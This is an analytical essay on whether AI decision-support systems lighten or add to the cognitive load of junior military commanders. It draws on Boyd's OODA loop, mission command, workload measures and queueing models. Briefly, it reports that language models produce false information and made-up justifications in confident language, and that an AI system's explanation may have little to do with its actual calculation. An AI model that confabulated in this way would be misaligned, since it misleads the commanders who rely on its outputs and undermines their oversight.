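# How AI decision support affects the cognitive load of junior military commanders in fast operations

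## Junior commanders, the decision cycle and AI decision support

Junior military commanders are the leaders, from squad to company level, who direct close combat within limits set by a superior. The term also covers their equivalents at sea, in the air and in operations centres. During the 2020s, armed forces began to give these leaders, and the headquarters above them, AI decision support systems to make decisions faster and better. These systems use machine learning to detect, predict, rank or recommend, but leave the decision to a person. Advocates expect the software to sift data and free that person to think, while Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that it burdens junior leaders with new work that training and recruitment are unlikely to make manageable.

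A captain commanding an infantry company has roughly 100 to 200 soldiers in three or four platoons. If one platoon comes under fire from a tree line, the captain has to estimate the size of the enemy force within a few minutes and decide which platoon will pin it down and which will move around it. Artillery may help, but the captain must first be sure that no friendly troops or civilians are near the point of impact. The captain also has to get the wounded evacuated and report to battalion headquarters. Most of the information comes in fragments over the radio from frightened people.

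An air battle manager sits at a console, in a radar aircraft or a control centre on the ground, and directs fighters that are out of sight. Suppose an unknown aircraft appears 150 kilometres away, approaching at 900 kilometres an hour. It will arrive in ten minutes, and in that time the battle manager must identify it, choose which fighters to send, check their fuel and missiles, and warn everyone else in the area. Unlike the captain, who is tired, exposed and short of data, the battle manager is seated and has plenty of it. Both work at a high tempo. Tempo is the rate at which a force must make and carry out decisions relative to its enemy and to events.

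### The decision cycle and mission command

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned military theorist, described fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. Each action changes the situation and gives both sides something new to observe. In the popular version, the side that completes the cycle faster wins because its enemy keeps responding to a situation that has already passed.

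In Boyd's own, less tidy version, orientation is at the centre of the cycle because it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". As Johnson reconstructs it from Boyd's briefings, orientation is how a person makes sense of what they observe, drawing on culture, inheritance, earlier experience and new information, and taking these apart and recombining them. For example, two captains may hear the same engine noise beyond a ridge. If one of them has fought an enemy that moves its tanks at dusk, that captain will recognise a threat, look in a different place and perhaps give the right order without comparing options. A commander who has misread the situation, however, will only reach the wrong action sooner by going through the cycle faster.

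Critics say Boyd's loop is too simple, puts too much emphasis on speed, cannot be tested and has little use outside air combat. Its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy. The analogy is useful here for showing where in a commander's thinking software intervenes.

Neither the captain nor the battle manager could keep up if every choice needed approval from above. The doctrine of mission command addresses this by having superiors state their intent and leave subordinates free to choose how to achieve it. Suppose a battalion commander wants a company to take a bridge. A detailed order gives the captain a route and a time. Under mission command, the captain also learns the purpose, which is to keep enemy reinforcements off the east bank until nightfall. If the enemy starts to ford the river upstream, the captain can leave the bridge and block the ford without asking for approval.

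This rests on trust and a shared outlook that units have to build beforehand. Boyd thought small units should run through quick cycles inside the slower rhythm of the levels above them, so that the whole force stays cohesive. This arrangement moves mental work down to junior commanders, since a captain must now keep the battalion's purpose in mind while directing the company's fight. Practice has often lagged behind doctrine. Johnson quotes General Mark Milley, then US Army chief of staff, calling his own service "overly centralized, overly bureaucratic, and overly risk averse". Combat may push decisions down to junior leaders anyway. In Ukraine, according to Military Times, Russian jamming has cut units off from their headquarters and pushed small-unit leaders to make consequential decisions with incomplete information and little guidance.

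### The strategic corporal

In January 1999 General Charles Krulak, then Commandant of the US Marine Corps, coined the term "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose choices have effects far above his rank. *The Strategic Corporal* (Krulak, 1999) follows a fictional squad leader, Corporal Hernandez, whose Marines guard a food distribution point in an African city. They are manning a roadblock by 7:00 a.m. By 9:35, a crowd is stoning them, gunmen from one militia have driven up to the barricade with a television crew behind them, a rival militia is crossing a nearby bridge, and a relief helicopter has crashed in flames a few blocks away.

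Hernandez goes over what he knows. His lieutenant is minutes away with another squad, the crash site lies in a neighbouring force's sector, and any shooting would probably kill civilians. He does not know what either militia intends. So he keeps his lookout on a rooftop and radios the neighbouring force, which has sent medics to the wreck, unaware that the militia is heading there. Reinforcements arrive, a local mediator calms the crowd, and the gunmen leave. Nearly everything Hernandez does well is orientation in Boyd's sense. The story gives a fair idea of how much a squad leader may have to hold in mind at once, though Krulak wrote it to end happily and it is not evidence of how real corporals perform.

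Krulak called this kind of operation the "three block war", because Marines might face the whole range of tactical problems within a few hours and three adjoining city blocks. He expected the hardest problems to be moral ones, so he wanted the Corps to recruit people of character, instil its values in them during recruit training, and continue their professional education throughout their careers. He asked senior leaders to mentor more and micromanage less, and to give non-commissioned officers real authority, hold them strictly accountable for how they used it, and allow them the "freedom to fail". Defense One's *Want to Understand the Future of War?* (2018) recounts that the Corps lengthened boot camp by ten days, drilled Marines in tactical decisions and added the Crucible, a 54-hour test on little food or sleep. Lieutenant Colonel Paul Kennedy, a Marine officer, still judged the strategic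 corporal "poorly recruited, insufficiently trained and educated" in *Equipping Our Strategic Corporal for 21st Century Warfare*.

Krulak had corporals and other enlisted leaders in mind. Later writers, Johnson among them, apply the phrase to junior officers too.

### What the software takes in and puts out

A prediction is an inference from data about something unknown, such as whether the shape under a camouflage net is an enemy vehicle. Judgment is deciding what matters and what to do, given the prediction. AI decision support systems produce predictions, but some of their outputs also include judgments.

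The simplest output is a detection. The software analyses drone video, satellite imagery or radar returns and draws a box around an object, with a label such as "armoured vehicle" and a confidence score, say 0.87. The score measures how strongly the model associates the object with the label. It can be read as the probability that the label is correct only if testers have checked it against known cases that resemble the present one. Somebody must also choose the score below which the software displays nothing. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real vehicles. In Boyd's terms, a detection aids observation, and the commander still has to work out what the vehicle is doing there.

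Software that produces a ranked target list goes further. It combines many detections with intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units and the weapons within range, then puts the targets in order, sometimes with a suggested weapon for each. The ranking depends on weights, such as how much more an air-defence launcher is worth than a fuel truck, so whoever set them has already made some of the commander's judgements.

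Other software generates courses of action, which are complete options for carrying out a mission. It takes in the task, the forces available, the terrain, supplies and assumptions about the enemy, and returns plans for the commander to choose from. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced plans that were 97 percent viable in less than a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. The trial lasted two weeks, the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, and experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable. "Viable" meant that a plan respected constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces, which is a much easier test than whether it would work against an enemy who reacts. According to the Center for Security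 and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, software can predict well where physical laws decide the outcome, as with the flight of a shell, but nobody has accurate models or direct data for predicting what people will do to one another.

Language models can summarize text such as reports, orders and message traffic. A summary directly affects orientation because it gives the commander a ready-made account of the situation. CSET warns that these models can produce false information in confident language, along with made-up justifications for it. Omissions are even harder to notice, because a commander who reads only the summary cannot see what the model left out.

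### Systems in service in late 2026

Three American systems cover most of these outputs. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops, grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage. It now shows on one map the feeds that used to be spread across eight or nine systems. A user can mark a detection, turn it into a target, compare courses of action and send the chosen one for execution, as the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, publicly demonstrated in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that this has cut the time from sensor to weapon from hours to minutes or less. It is less clear how far commanders will use Maven to command as well as to see. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled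 decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) called these "two fundamentally different things".

Maven was first used near the top of the US military and has since spread to lower levels. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command, the highest level of US operational headquarters, was using it by March 2026. In June an Army team trained twelve soldiers of a support group in Puerto Rico, a colonel's command, to move their command post onto it, according to *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026), published by DVIDS, the military's own news service. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that a Marine Corps licence opened accounts to personnel "at any echelon" from 1 October, and that about 5,500 Marines had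 used the system in a single month that summer. Access to an account does not mean that a squad leader can use Maven in the field. The documented use is mostly in staffs and command posts, so a rifle company probably receives targets, warnings or orders that a headquarters has drawn from Maven.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on 25 June 2026, serves higher levels of command. Its partners are the Pacific, Southern and European Commands. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, its agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, analyse operational data and recommend courses of action, with decision-making and predictive targeting as the first uses. The Pentagon promises options "within seconds" and, in a statement that Defense One (2026) reported, denies that the network selects or strikes targets autonomously.

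The GenAI.mil portal gives about three million personnel access to commercial language models, which they can use to summarise policy, draft documents and write reports (ExecutiveGov, *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). A version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information went live there on 31 August (Oliverio, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026). The headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a senior official's figure, which suggests that many junior leaders have tried the portal. A lieutenant is therefore most likely to have used AI as a desk assistant, while the tools built for fighting remain largely with headquarters. The Army is trying to narrow that gap. An officer of its 4th Infantry Division told Osborn (2026), in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons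 Systems For War*, that commanders at all echelons can now access a shared layer of data, though the article is promotional in tone.

### Cognitive load and its measurement

A general can share the thinking with a staff, in which each section handles part of the information and reports its conclusions upwards. A company commander has a second-in-command, a senior sergeant, and perhaps an artillery observer and a radio operator. Most of them are busy with the same fight, so much of the cognitive load stays with the commander.

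Cognitive load is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and working memory, which keeps information available for immediate use. Psychologists often put the capacity of working memory at around four items. When demand exceeds capacity, people forget tasks, fixate on one part of the problem or fall back on habit. In its account of the Puerto Rico training, the Army credits Maven with "reducing physical and cognitive demands on staff". Testing such a claim requires measuring load, and every available measure misses some aspects of it.

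The most widely used is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales:

- mental demand
- physical demand
- temporal demand, or time pressure
- performance, where a high score means a poor result
- effort
- frustration

In the original version, the person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked. The overall score is found by multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15. Suppose a captain gives ratings of 80, 20, 90, 40, 70 and 60, in the order above, with weights of 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1. The weighted score is about 75. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 60, so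 scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same method.

The questionnaire is cheap and needs no equipment, but it relies on memory. A single score for a twenty-minute engagement can combine eighteen bearable minutes with two overwhelming ones, and knowing how the fight ended may affect the answers. If software reduces time pressure but adds mental demand, the overall score may also hardly change, even though the work has changed substantially.

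A secondary task measures cognitive load as it happens. The person does the main job while also responding to a small extra signal, such as pressing a button when a wrist buzzer vibrates. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main job leaves little spare capacity. However, the extra task adds load, and people under pressure may ignore it. It can also miss the kind of load that matters, since a spoken signal may reveal little about a job that overloads the eyes. In an exercise, researchers can avoid some of these problems by timing how quickly a commander answers routine radio calls.

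Eye and heart measures do not interrupt the person being studied. Pupils widen with mental effort, blinks tend to become rarer during demanding visual tasks, and eye-tracking shows where people look, though not what they have understood. Under mental load, the heart tends to beat faster and more regularly. But changes in light affect pupil size more than mental effort does, and heat, fear and running in body armour all affect the heart. These instruments therefore suit a seated battle manager far better than a captain in the field.

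A low reading on any of these load measures can mean either that the AI has eased the commander's work or that the commander is not checking its output. A captain who checks a recommended target against the drone feed, the map and the last radio report will find the task demanding. Another who accepts the recommendation at a glance will find it easy, answer every buzz on the wrist and keep a steady pulse. The second captain may be showing automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. To distinguish this from real relief, an experimenter has to record whether the decisions were right and include cases in which the machine was wrong.

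## Does AI lighten or add to the junior commander's load?

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that software can take over part of a junior commander's work. They disagree about how much new work the software creates and who will have to do it.

### Cheap prediction and the demand for judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) applies an idea from economics to war. When a technology makes a product cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it. Cheaper bread, for example, sells more butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that because machine learning makes prediction easier, armed forces will make many more predictions, and will need more of the good data and clear judgment that make predictions useful.

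In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier version of the theory, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They match these parts to Boyd's OODA loop, with prediction in place of orientation, but prediction is narrower than what Boyd meant by orientation. Software may predict that an enemy column will reach a ford at dusk, but the captain still has to work out what the enemy wants there.

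On this theory, a machine can replace a person only under two conditions. There must be plenty of relevant and reliable data, and somebody must be able to say in advance what to do about each possible prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay illustrate the second condition from medicine. Some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, so a hospital could automate the whole step. Treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so a doctor has to judge each case afresh. Combining the two conditions gives four cases:

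| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment that people can define in advance** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, because poor data can lead to targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines share the work, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

A captain whose platoon is under fire from a tree line has sparse data and a difficult judgment to make. An air battle manager also faces difficult judgments but has plenty of radar data, so that job is one for people and machines to share. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that guiding and auditing the machine takes a lot of human effort, so sharing the job may not lighten the load. The most dangerous case is probably sparse data with a clear objective. "Destroy every rocket launcher" is easy to write into software,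 but the software will apply that instruction to anything it misidentifies as a launcher.

The same conditions affect who makes the decisions. If a general can define a judgment once and have machines apply it thousands of times, authority moves to the top. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that most cases in war will instead need their own judgment, which spreads decisions outward to the people nearest the facts. Junior personnel will then have to decide whether the data behind a prediction are sound and work out how the system can serve the mission. The strategic corporal must also be a "talented hacker", able to reprogram a system when something unforeseen happens. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, their summary of the study for general readers in The National Interest, adds that junior personnel will take on more responsibility for keeping AI systems in line with military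 objectives.

An intelligent enemy will make all this harder, because once it learns what a system predicts well, it has a reason to change its tactics, plant false data, or present targets that raise moral objections. Recent work also supports the premise about scarce data. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, lists collection problems, corrupted data, legal limits, classification rules and spoofing among the reasons why adequate data are often unavailable. Brenner is writing about strategic surprise, but most of these obstacles probably also affect a company or a control centre.

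None of this shows that any one person's load will rise. If an army needs more judgment in total, it may ask more of each captain or employ more people to share the work. Guided weapons, a useful precedent, let smaller forces do the work of large ones, but choosing and coordinating precise strikes took more complex command arrangements, and headquarters grew. In a later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay expects armed forces that adopt AI to adopt more formal procedures too, and warns of "unmanageable administrative complexity". That would also be a burden, but a slower one than Johnson has in mind. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to bring delays and confusion more than speed.

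### Johnson's argument

Johnson cites the theory of prediction and judgment and draws a more pessimistic conclusion about the individual leader. His argument has five steps:

1. A system's predictions get worse where data are sparse, poor or tampered with, or where conditions have changed since its training.
2. War constantly produces such conditions. Somebody must therefore judge whether outputs are reliable, whether they are ethically sound, and whether the system needs recalibrating.
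3. In a fast operation this falls on the tactical leader, who must do it in real time.
4. Added to the rest of the leader's work, the burden "will likely be too great".
5. Training and recruitment are unlikely to solve the problem.

The first two steps are the strongest. Engineers train most systems on a fixed set of past examples, while an enemy tries to do something new. Johnson is thinking of tasks such as tracking insurgents or supplying targets to armed drones, where last month's pattern may be a poor guide to today's. Recalibration, in his broad sense, may require a leader to change the data behind the system, the tasks it performs, or the division of work between it and the soldiers. To do all this, he writes, junior leaders would have to become military, political and technological "geniuses", a word he borrows from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for a commander's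 ability to see the way through uncertainty.

The third and fourth steps depend on tempo. Examining an output more closely takes time, which the enemy can use during a firefight. Johnson also observes that people under stress, with too much data, tend to leave the thinking to the machine. A captain who has stopped checking may feel no strain, so "too great" makes most sense if it refers to the load of doing the job properly.

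Johnson draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell to make a related point. Software that decides what to show people, without disclosing what it left out, has power over what they can think about. Johnson weighs this against the promise of a lower cognitive load, because filtering information to spare a commander's attention also limits what the commander sees.

Johnson offers little evidence for the last two steps. For the sentence about the burden, he cites only Nina Kollars's 2015 article on soldier-led adaptation in Iraq and Vietnam, which cannot have measured the load of systems that armies began to give junior leaders in the 2020s. Its subject fits better with his concession in the same passage that junior officers have used technology inventively in the past. He cites nothing for his claim about training and recruitment, and he later calls professional military training and education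 "critical". The two statements are compatible if he thinks training is necessary but not enough, but to show that he would need evidence of how much training improves performance, and he offers none. He does, however, present his own article as theory that should guide later empirical work.

Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, give a reason in *Alien Oracles* (2025) that Johnson does not. They argue that the more original a machine's recommendation is, the harder it will be for a commander to see why it is right. In their example, experts thought a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was a mistake until it helped to win the game. The commander could ask the system for an explanation, but it may give a plausible one that has little to do with its actual calculation, so the explanation needs checking too. They call training people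 to be better sceptics "insufficient" because scepticism takes time. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis, in which leaders slowed down as they questioned the system's logic.

This is a serious objection to relying on training alone, but it applies more to generals than to squad leaders. Hill and Blair write about operational and strategic plans, where a recommendation can be both strange and brilliant. When AI marks a vehicle with a box, the output is much simpler, and a captain can sometimes check it by asking a platoon to look.

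### Tactical generals

Johnson adds that junior commanders face pressure from their superiors as well as from the enemy and the machine. He uses the term "tactical generals", the subject of a 2009 essay by Peter W. Singer, for senior officers who use live data to run small actions from far away. AI makes this easier by combining many feeds into a picture that a general can follow. Senior officers are understandably tempted to intervene, since they know their own intent better than anyone else does.

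Suppose the division commander is watching the tree line on the same drone feed as the captain, sees that one platoon has stopped, and asks why. The captain must explain that the platoon is waiting for a casualty to be moved off the road, while still directing the other platoons and talking to the artillery. If the division commander takes over the decision, the captain has one fewer to make but must fit the rest of the plan around it. Johnson expects such intervention to increase the pressure on junior leaders to speed up, though he leaves open how tactical generals and strategic corporals will affect one another. Occasional intervention may well be worse for the captain than complete control, because the captain must stay ready both to decide and to be overruled.

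He also fears that officers who rarely make their own decisions may lack experience when jamming cuts the link to headquarters. He worries too that subordinates may stop objecting to detailed orders from a superior who has a machine-made picture of the situation, even when what they can see on the ground contradicts that picture.

Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex organisations. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in, so it needs central control that can act at once. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, so it needs people on the spot who can respond to surprises. When a system has both properties, there is no good place to put authority. Johnson thinks AI will make military command more complex and more tightly coupled, so he is not reassured by moving decisions up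 or down the chain of command.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, a paper in The Defence Horizon Journal, describes the same danger in historical terms. Prussian officers developed mission command in the nineteenth century largely because armies moved too fast and were too spread out for one person to direct. Networks and AI weaken that practical reason for delegating. The paper quotes a French Army observation that centralising digital tools can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". This is one army's comment on its own experience and concerns digital tools in general, but it is closer to evidence than most of what either side offers. The paper still reaches a hopeful conclusion.

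### The case that AI empowers junior leaders

The strongest argument that AI lightens the load starts from the fact that junior leaders are already overloaded, mainly with information. More information improves decisions only up to a point, after which it makes them worse. If software can reduce the volume before it reaches the captain, and if some of that software runs on equipment the company carries, the captain can understand the situation sooner and act without waiting for headquarters. AI would then strengthen mission command by giving junior leaders a better basis for the decisions doctrine already lets them make.

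Matei and Reed (2025) give the fullest account of the filtering in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*. Matei, a professor of communication at Purdue University, and Reed, an Army intelligence warrant officer, argue that mission command works best when information flows are deliberately unequal, with abundant detail going up and short guidance coming down. Software first organises raw video, reports and sensor data so that other programs can search them. It then extracts what bears on a few questions that the commander and staff have chosen beforehand. In one of their examples, a battalion commander receives a single message that the main supply route is compromised, with a recommendation for an alternative within four hours, instead of 40 separate updates about collapsed bridges.

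Filtering reduces how much the commander has to read, and anyone who has had to piece together a situation from scattered radio reports would probably welcome that. But it also makes the commander depend on someone else's judgment about which facts about the bridges matter. If the alternative route can carry trucks but not armoured vehicles, the commander has to hope that the software or the staff kept that detail.

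In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025), Jensen, a scholar and reserve officer, and Kwon, a major general at Army headquarters, imagine an infantry company in 2028. Its commander uses drones, satellites and a predictive model of the terrain to find the ground that protects the company's flank, and sends a platoon there. Algorithms suggest places to engage the enemy, and the platoon leaders refine the suggestions and issue quick orders. Jensen and Kwon also imagine a soldier eventually giving intent to a swarm of machines much as a commander gives it to subordinates, by stating the objective, the wider purpose and the limits. The machines would report the mission's chance of success.

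*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* adds that small systems built into front-line equipment could analyse data without direction from above. This matters for Johnson's argument because jamming would then cut off less of a junior leader's help. According to the paper, AI's effect depends on command culture. Western forces, which have long taught subordinates to take the initiative, may use AI to empower them, while a force that distrusts its junior leaders could use the same tools to monitor them. General Milley's complaint about his own over-centralised army suggests that an army can teach initiative without having a culture that supports it.

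Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly says that AI lets people hand over technical and tactical detail and spend more time on higher-level choices, such as compliance with the law of war, but only "in a perfect world". Handing over tactical detail may suit a colonel better than a squad leader. That detail is most of a squad leader's job, and losing touch with it could make the higher-level choices harder.

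White (2026), a deputy director at the US Army War College, cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that experienced leaders usually recognise a pattern and respond to it without comparing lists of options. White thinks new displays automate this recognition. But if Klein is right, course-of-action software that offers an experienced captain four ranked plans may add a comparison the captain would not otherwise have made. The software would be more helpful to a novice, or to a staff with time to weigh the plans.

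The evidence for the optimistic case is no stronger than Johnson's. Jensen and Kwon's company is imaginary, and Matei and Reed acknowledge that their opening scene, in which a Ukrainian captain calls a strike after a single alert, is fictional. Matei and Reed also cite reported time savings, including Maven's faster processing of satellite imagery and the results of a student simulation at West Point, but these figures measure speed, not load. All these writers also qualify their case. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* accepts that junior leaders under time pressure will probably follow recommendations without scrutiny. Matei and Reed cite Johnson on the risk of micromanagement. Jensen and Kwon say that the Army will fall short unless it changes how it educates leaders, so their case depends on the remedy that Johnson doubts.

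### Must one leader do all three tasks alone?

Johnson describes subordinate commanders as "singularly tasked with completing the entire OODA loop". Much of his conclusion depends on this arrangement, but he does not show that armed forces will adopt it. Three demanding tasks may well be too much for one captain in contact with the enemy, but less so if analysts, engineers, lawyers and other commanders take on large parts of them.

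Several proposals would divide the work. Matei and Reed describe a French design in which the commander and staff review alerts, adjust the thresholds and recalibrate the system. They also want the Army to keep placing software engineers with the units that use the tools. Jensen and Kwon expect reprogramming to happen at the front and in safer places to the rear. These arrangements would take technical work away from the captain, as long as the captain can reach the people doing it.

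White would have commanders make some of the judgments before combat. He thinks military systems are drifting towards acting automatically once a prediction passes a set level of confidence, and that commanders must decide beforehand what that level should be. They might demand near-certainty in a tense stand-off, where a mistaken shot could start a war, and accept less when missiles are already on the way. Software that only makes recommendations could use a similar threshold to filter what appears on the captain's screen. White adds other duties, including teams that try to deceive their own side's AI and surprise audits in which staffs reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. Total work could easily rise even as the captain's workload during combat falls.

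Hill and Blair propose having AI systems check one another. Artillery units fire only when independently calculated solutions match. Similarly, a recommendation would reach the commander only if separately developed AI systems agreed on it, and a human would examine any disagreement. Suppose two systems label aircraft as hostile or not hostile, and each is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. If their errors are independent, they will agree on the right answer in 81 cases, disagree in 18, and agree on the wrong answer in one. The battle manager then has 18 cases to examine instead of 100. But if the developers trained both systems on the same recordings, the systems may share the same weaknesses. In the worst case they always agree, and all ten errors reach the commander apparently confirmed by a second system. The less independent the systems are, the less the saving in human effort is worth, and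 a junior commander cannot judge their independence in the field.

The ethical task is harder to delegate. A headquarters can set the rules and a lawyer can review a list of targets, but the captain may be the only person who sees a family come out of the building. Dividing the work can also leave gaps in responsibility. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that as judgment spreads, "everyone is responsible, and no one is". The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* likewise finds that human agency in these systems is spread across many places and networked machines, and treats this as a basic operational, ethical and legal difficulty that better design alone will not remove.

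Johnson's picture is thus wrong in general but may be right at particular moments. Maven's main documented users are still staffs and command posts, so a rifle company probably receives outputs that other people have already handled. If jamming cuts off those people, or the situation changes after they finish their work, all three tasks can fall to the leader who is left, who may also be the least prepared for them after depending on the others until then.

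### What evidence would count

Johnson mostly counts the work that AI adds, while the optimists mostly count the work it removes, and a captain's load depends on both. Suppose a captain spends six minutes in every ten piecing reports together, and software cuts this to one. If checking a recommendation properly takes 40 seconds, the five minutes saved are enough for seven checks. With an eighth recommendation in those ten minutes, checking would take more time than the software saved. Real work does not divide up so neatly, but the same software could lighten the load on a quiet day and add to it during an attack.

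An exercise could test Johnson's claim by having junior leaders carry out their normal duties under realistic pressure, using a system with planted errors, some caused by a change in conditions. Other leaders would fight the same scenarios without the system. If those with the system caught the errors and directed their units at least as well as those without it, the result would count against his fourth step. If only trained leaders managed this, it would count against his fifth step, but the fourth could still hold for untrained leaders. Neither Johnson nor the optimists report such a comparison.

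The optimistic case would be weaker if leaders worked faster and reported less strain but approved more of the wrong recommendations. Because it claims that AI makes junior leaders more independent, it would also be weaker if units performed well only with support from engineers and a reliable network. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument would be weaker if an army automated combat tasks, rather than supply and paperwork, and then fought equally well with fewer or less skilled people making judgments at the front.

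The argument about tactical generals is probably the easiest to check. Researchers could run the same exercise with and without a live feed to higher headquarters and compare the message logs. They could count the orders that specify how a captain should do something as well as what to achieve, and time how long the captain spends answering questions from above.

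## How machine speed changes the number of decisions and the time for each

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers practise finding, choosing and striking targets, first in simulations and eventually with live ammunition. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, where each decision is to choose or dismiss a target.

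If a cell of 20 people makes 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision can take at most 72 seconds of one person's time on average. If an analyst and an approving officer both have to look at every target, they get an average of 36 seconds each. A cell of 2,000 people making 1,000 decisions an hour would have two person-hours for each decision.

Few decisions need two hours, and many need only a glance. If 900 of the 1,000 are obvious dismissals that take 20 seconds each, they use 18,000 seconds in total, which leaves nine minutes of one person's time for each of the other 100. A target of 1,000 an hour could therefore be comfortable or unachievable, depending on how many decisions are easy.

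Probasco presents the 1,000 decisions as a goal the Army has not yet reached. Her comparison of the two cells draws on interviews and a visit to one exercise, and she withheld details of the system because it is still in use. The comparison is good evidence that a small cell can keep pace with a very large one, but weaker evidence about how carefully anyone checked each target.

### How a backlog forms

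Even people who have enough time on average can fall behind, because work does not arrive at regular intervals. A simple model from queueing theory shows how quickly this happens. Suppose software sends a battle manager λ items an hour, and the battle manager can check μ items an hour. The average delay, from the moment an item arrives to the end of its check, is

average delay = 1 / (μ − λ)

If a check takes one minute on average, μ is 60. The model then gives these results:

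| Items arriving per hour | Average delay | Average number of items waiting or under check |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 minutes | 2 |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 11 |
| 59 | 1 hour | 59 |
| 60 or more | grows without end | grows without end |

Increasing the load from 40 to 55 items an hour adds just over a third to the work but quadruples the delay. At 55 items an hour, an unknown aircraft ten minutes away would be overhead before the battle manager had dealt with it, if it took as long as the average item. At 40 items an hour, the battle manager is idle for a third of the time and may look underused to a superior, but needs that time to handle the next burst of work.

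The formula assumes that one person checks one item at a time. Items arrive at random around a steady average rate, and the length of the checks also varies at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. The formula also assumes that the person never tires, skips an item or speeds up, and that the situation lasts long enough for the averages to settle.

Most of these assumptions fail in combat, so real delays can be shorter or longer than calculated. If every check took exactly one minute, the average delay at 55 items an hour would be 6.5 minutes instead of 12. But a raid by 30 aircraft produces 30 items almost at once, and the last of them is not cleared for half an hour, even if the rest of the day is quiet. The exact figures therefore matter less than how delay grows, slowly at first and then very steeply as spare time runs out.

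A battle manager who has fallen behind can catch up by checking each item less thoroughly. At 55 items an hour, cutting the average check from 60 seconds to 30 reduces the average delay from 12 minutes to 55 seconds. This large, immediate reward for taking less care may help explain how busy, conscientious people gradually develop automation bias.

The unit can instead drop items or add people. If only 40 of the 55 items reach the battle manager, the delay returns to three minutes, and dropping the other 15 does no harm as long as they did not matter. If two battle managers share one queue of 55 items an hour, the average item clears in about 76 seconds without rushing. However, extra checkers offset some of the staff savings that made the software attractive, and a rifle company has few people to spare.

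### Accuracy when the work arrives too fast

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, measured how accuracy changes when people have more items than they can check. They recruited members of the public to watch a simulated radar screen and gave them rules for deciding whether a moving object was hostile from details such as its speed, altitude and origin. Classifying one object took 9 to 15 seconds on average. Each person then completed 24 two-minute rounds, each with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects.

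Someone who followed the rules perfectly would catch 87 percent of the hostile objects and wrongly label 4.6 percent of the harmless ones as hostile. Participants did worse as the number of objects rose. In a very simple model that came reasonably close to their results, a person spends 12 seconds on each object, finishes ten, and leaves the rest to the computer, which has about a 50 percent chance of labelling each one correctly. With 15 objects, the model predicts that about 75 percent of hostile objects will be caught and about 20 percent of harmless ones will be labelled hostile. This suggests that participants did worse mostly because they ran out of time. There is less evidence that they applied the rules badly to the objects they did reach.

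The true effect may be larger. Kaza and colleagues discarded the data of the 10 of 28 participants who had completed less than 55 percent of their tasks. Some of them may not have been trying, but others may have struggled most with the load.

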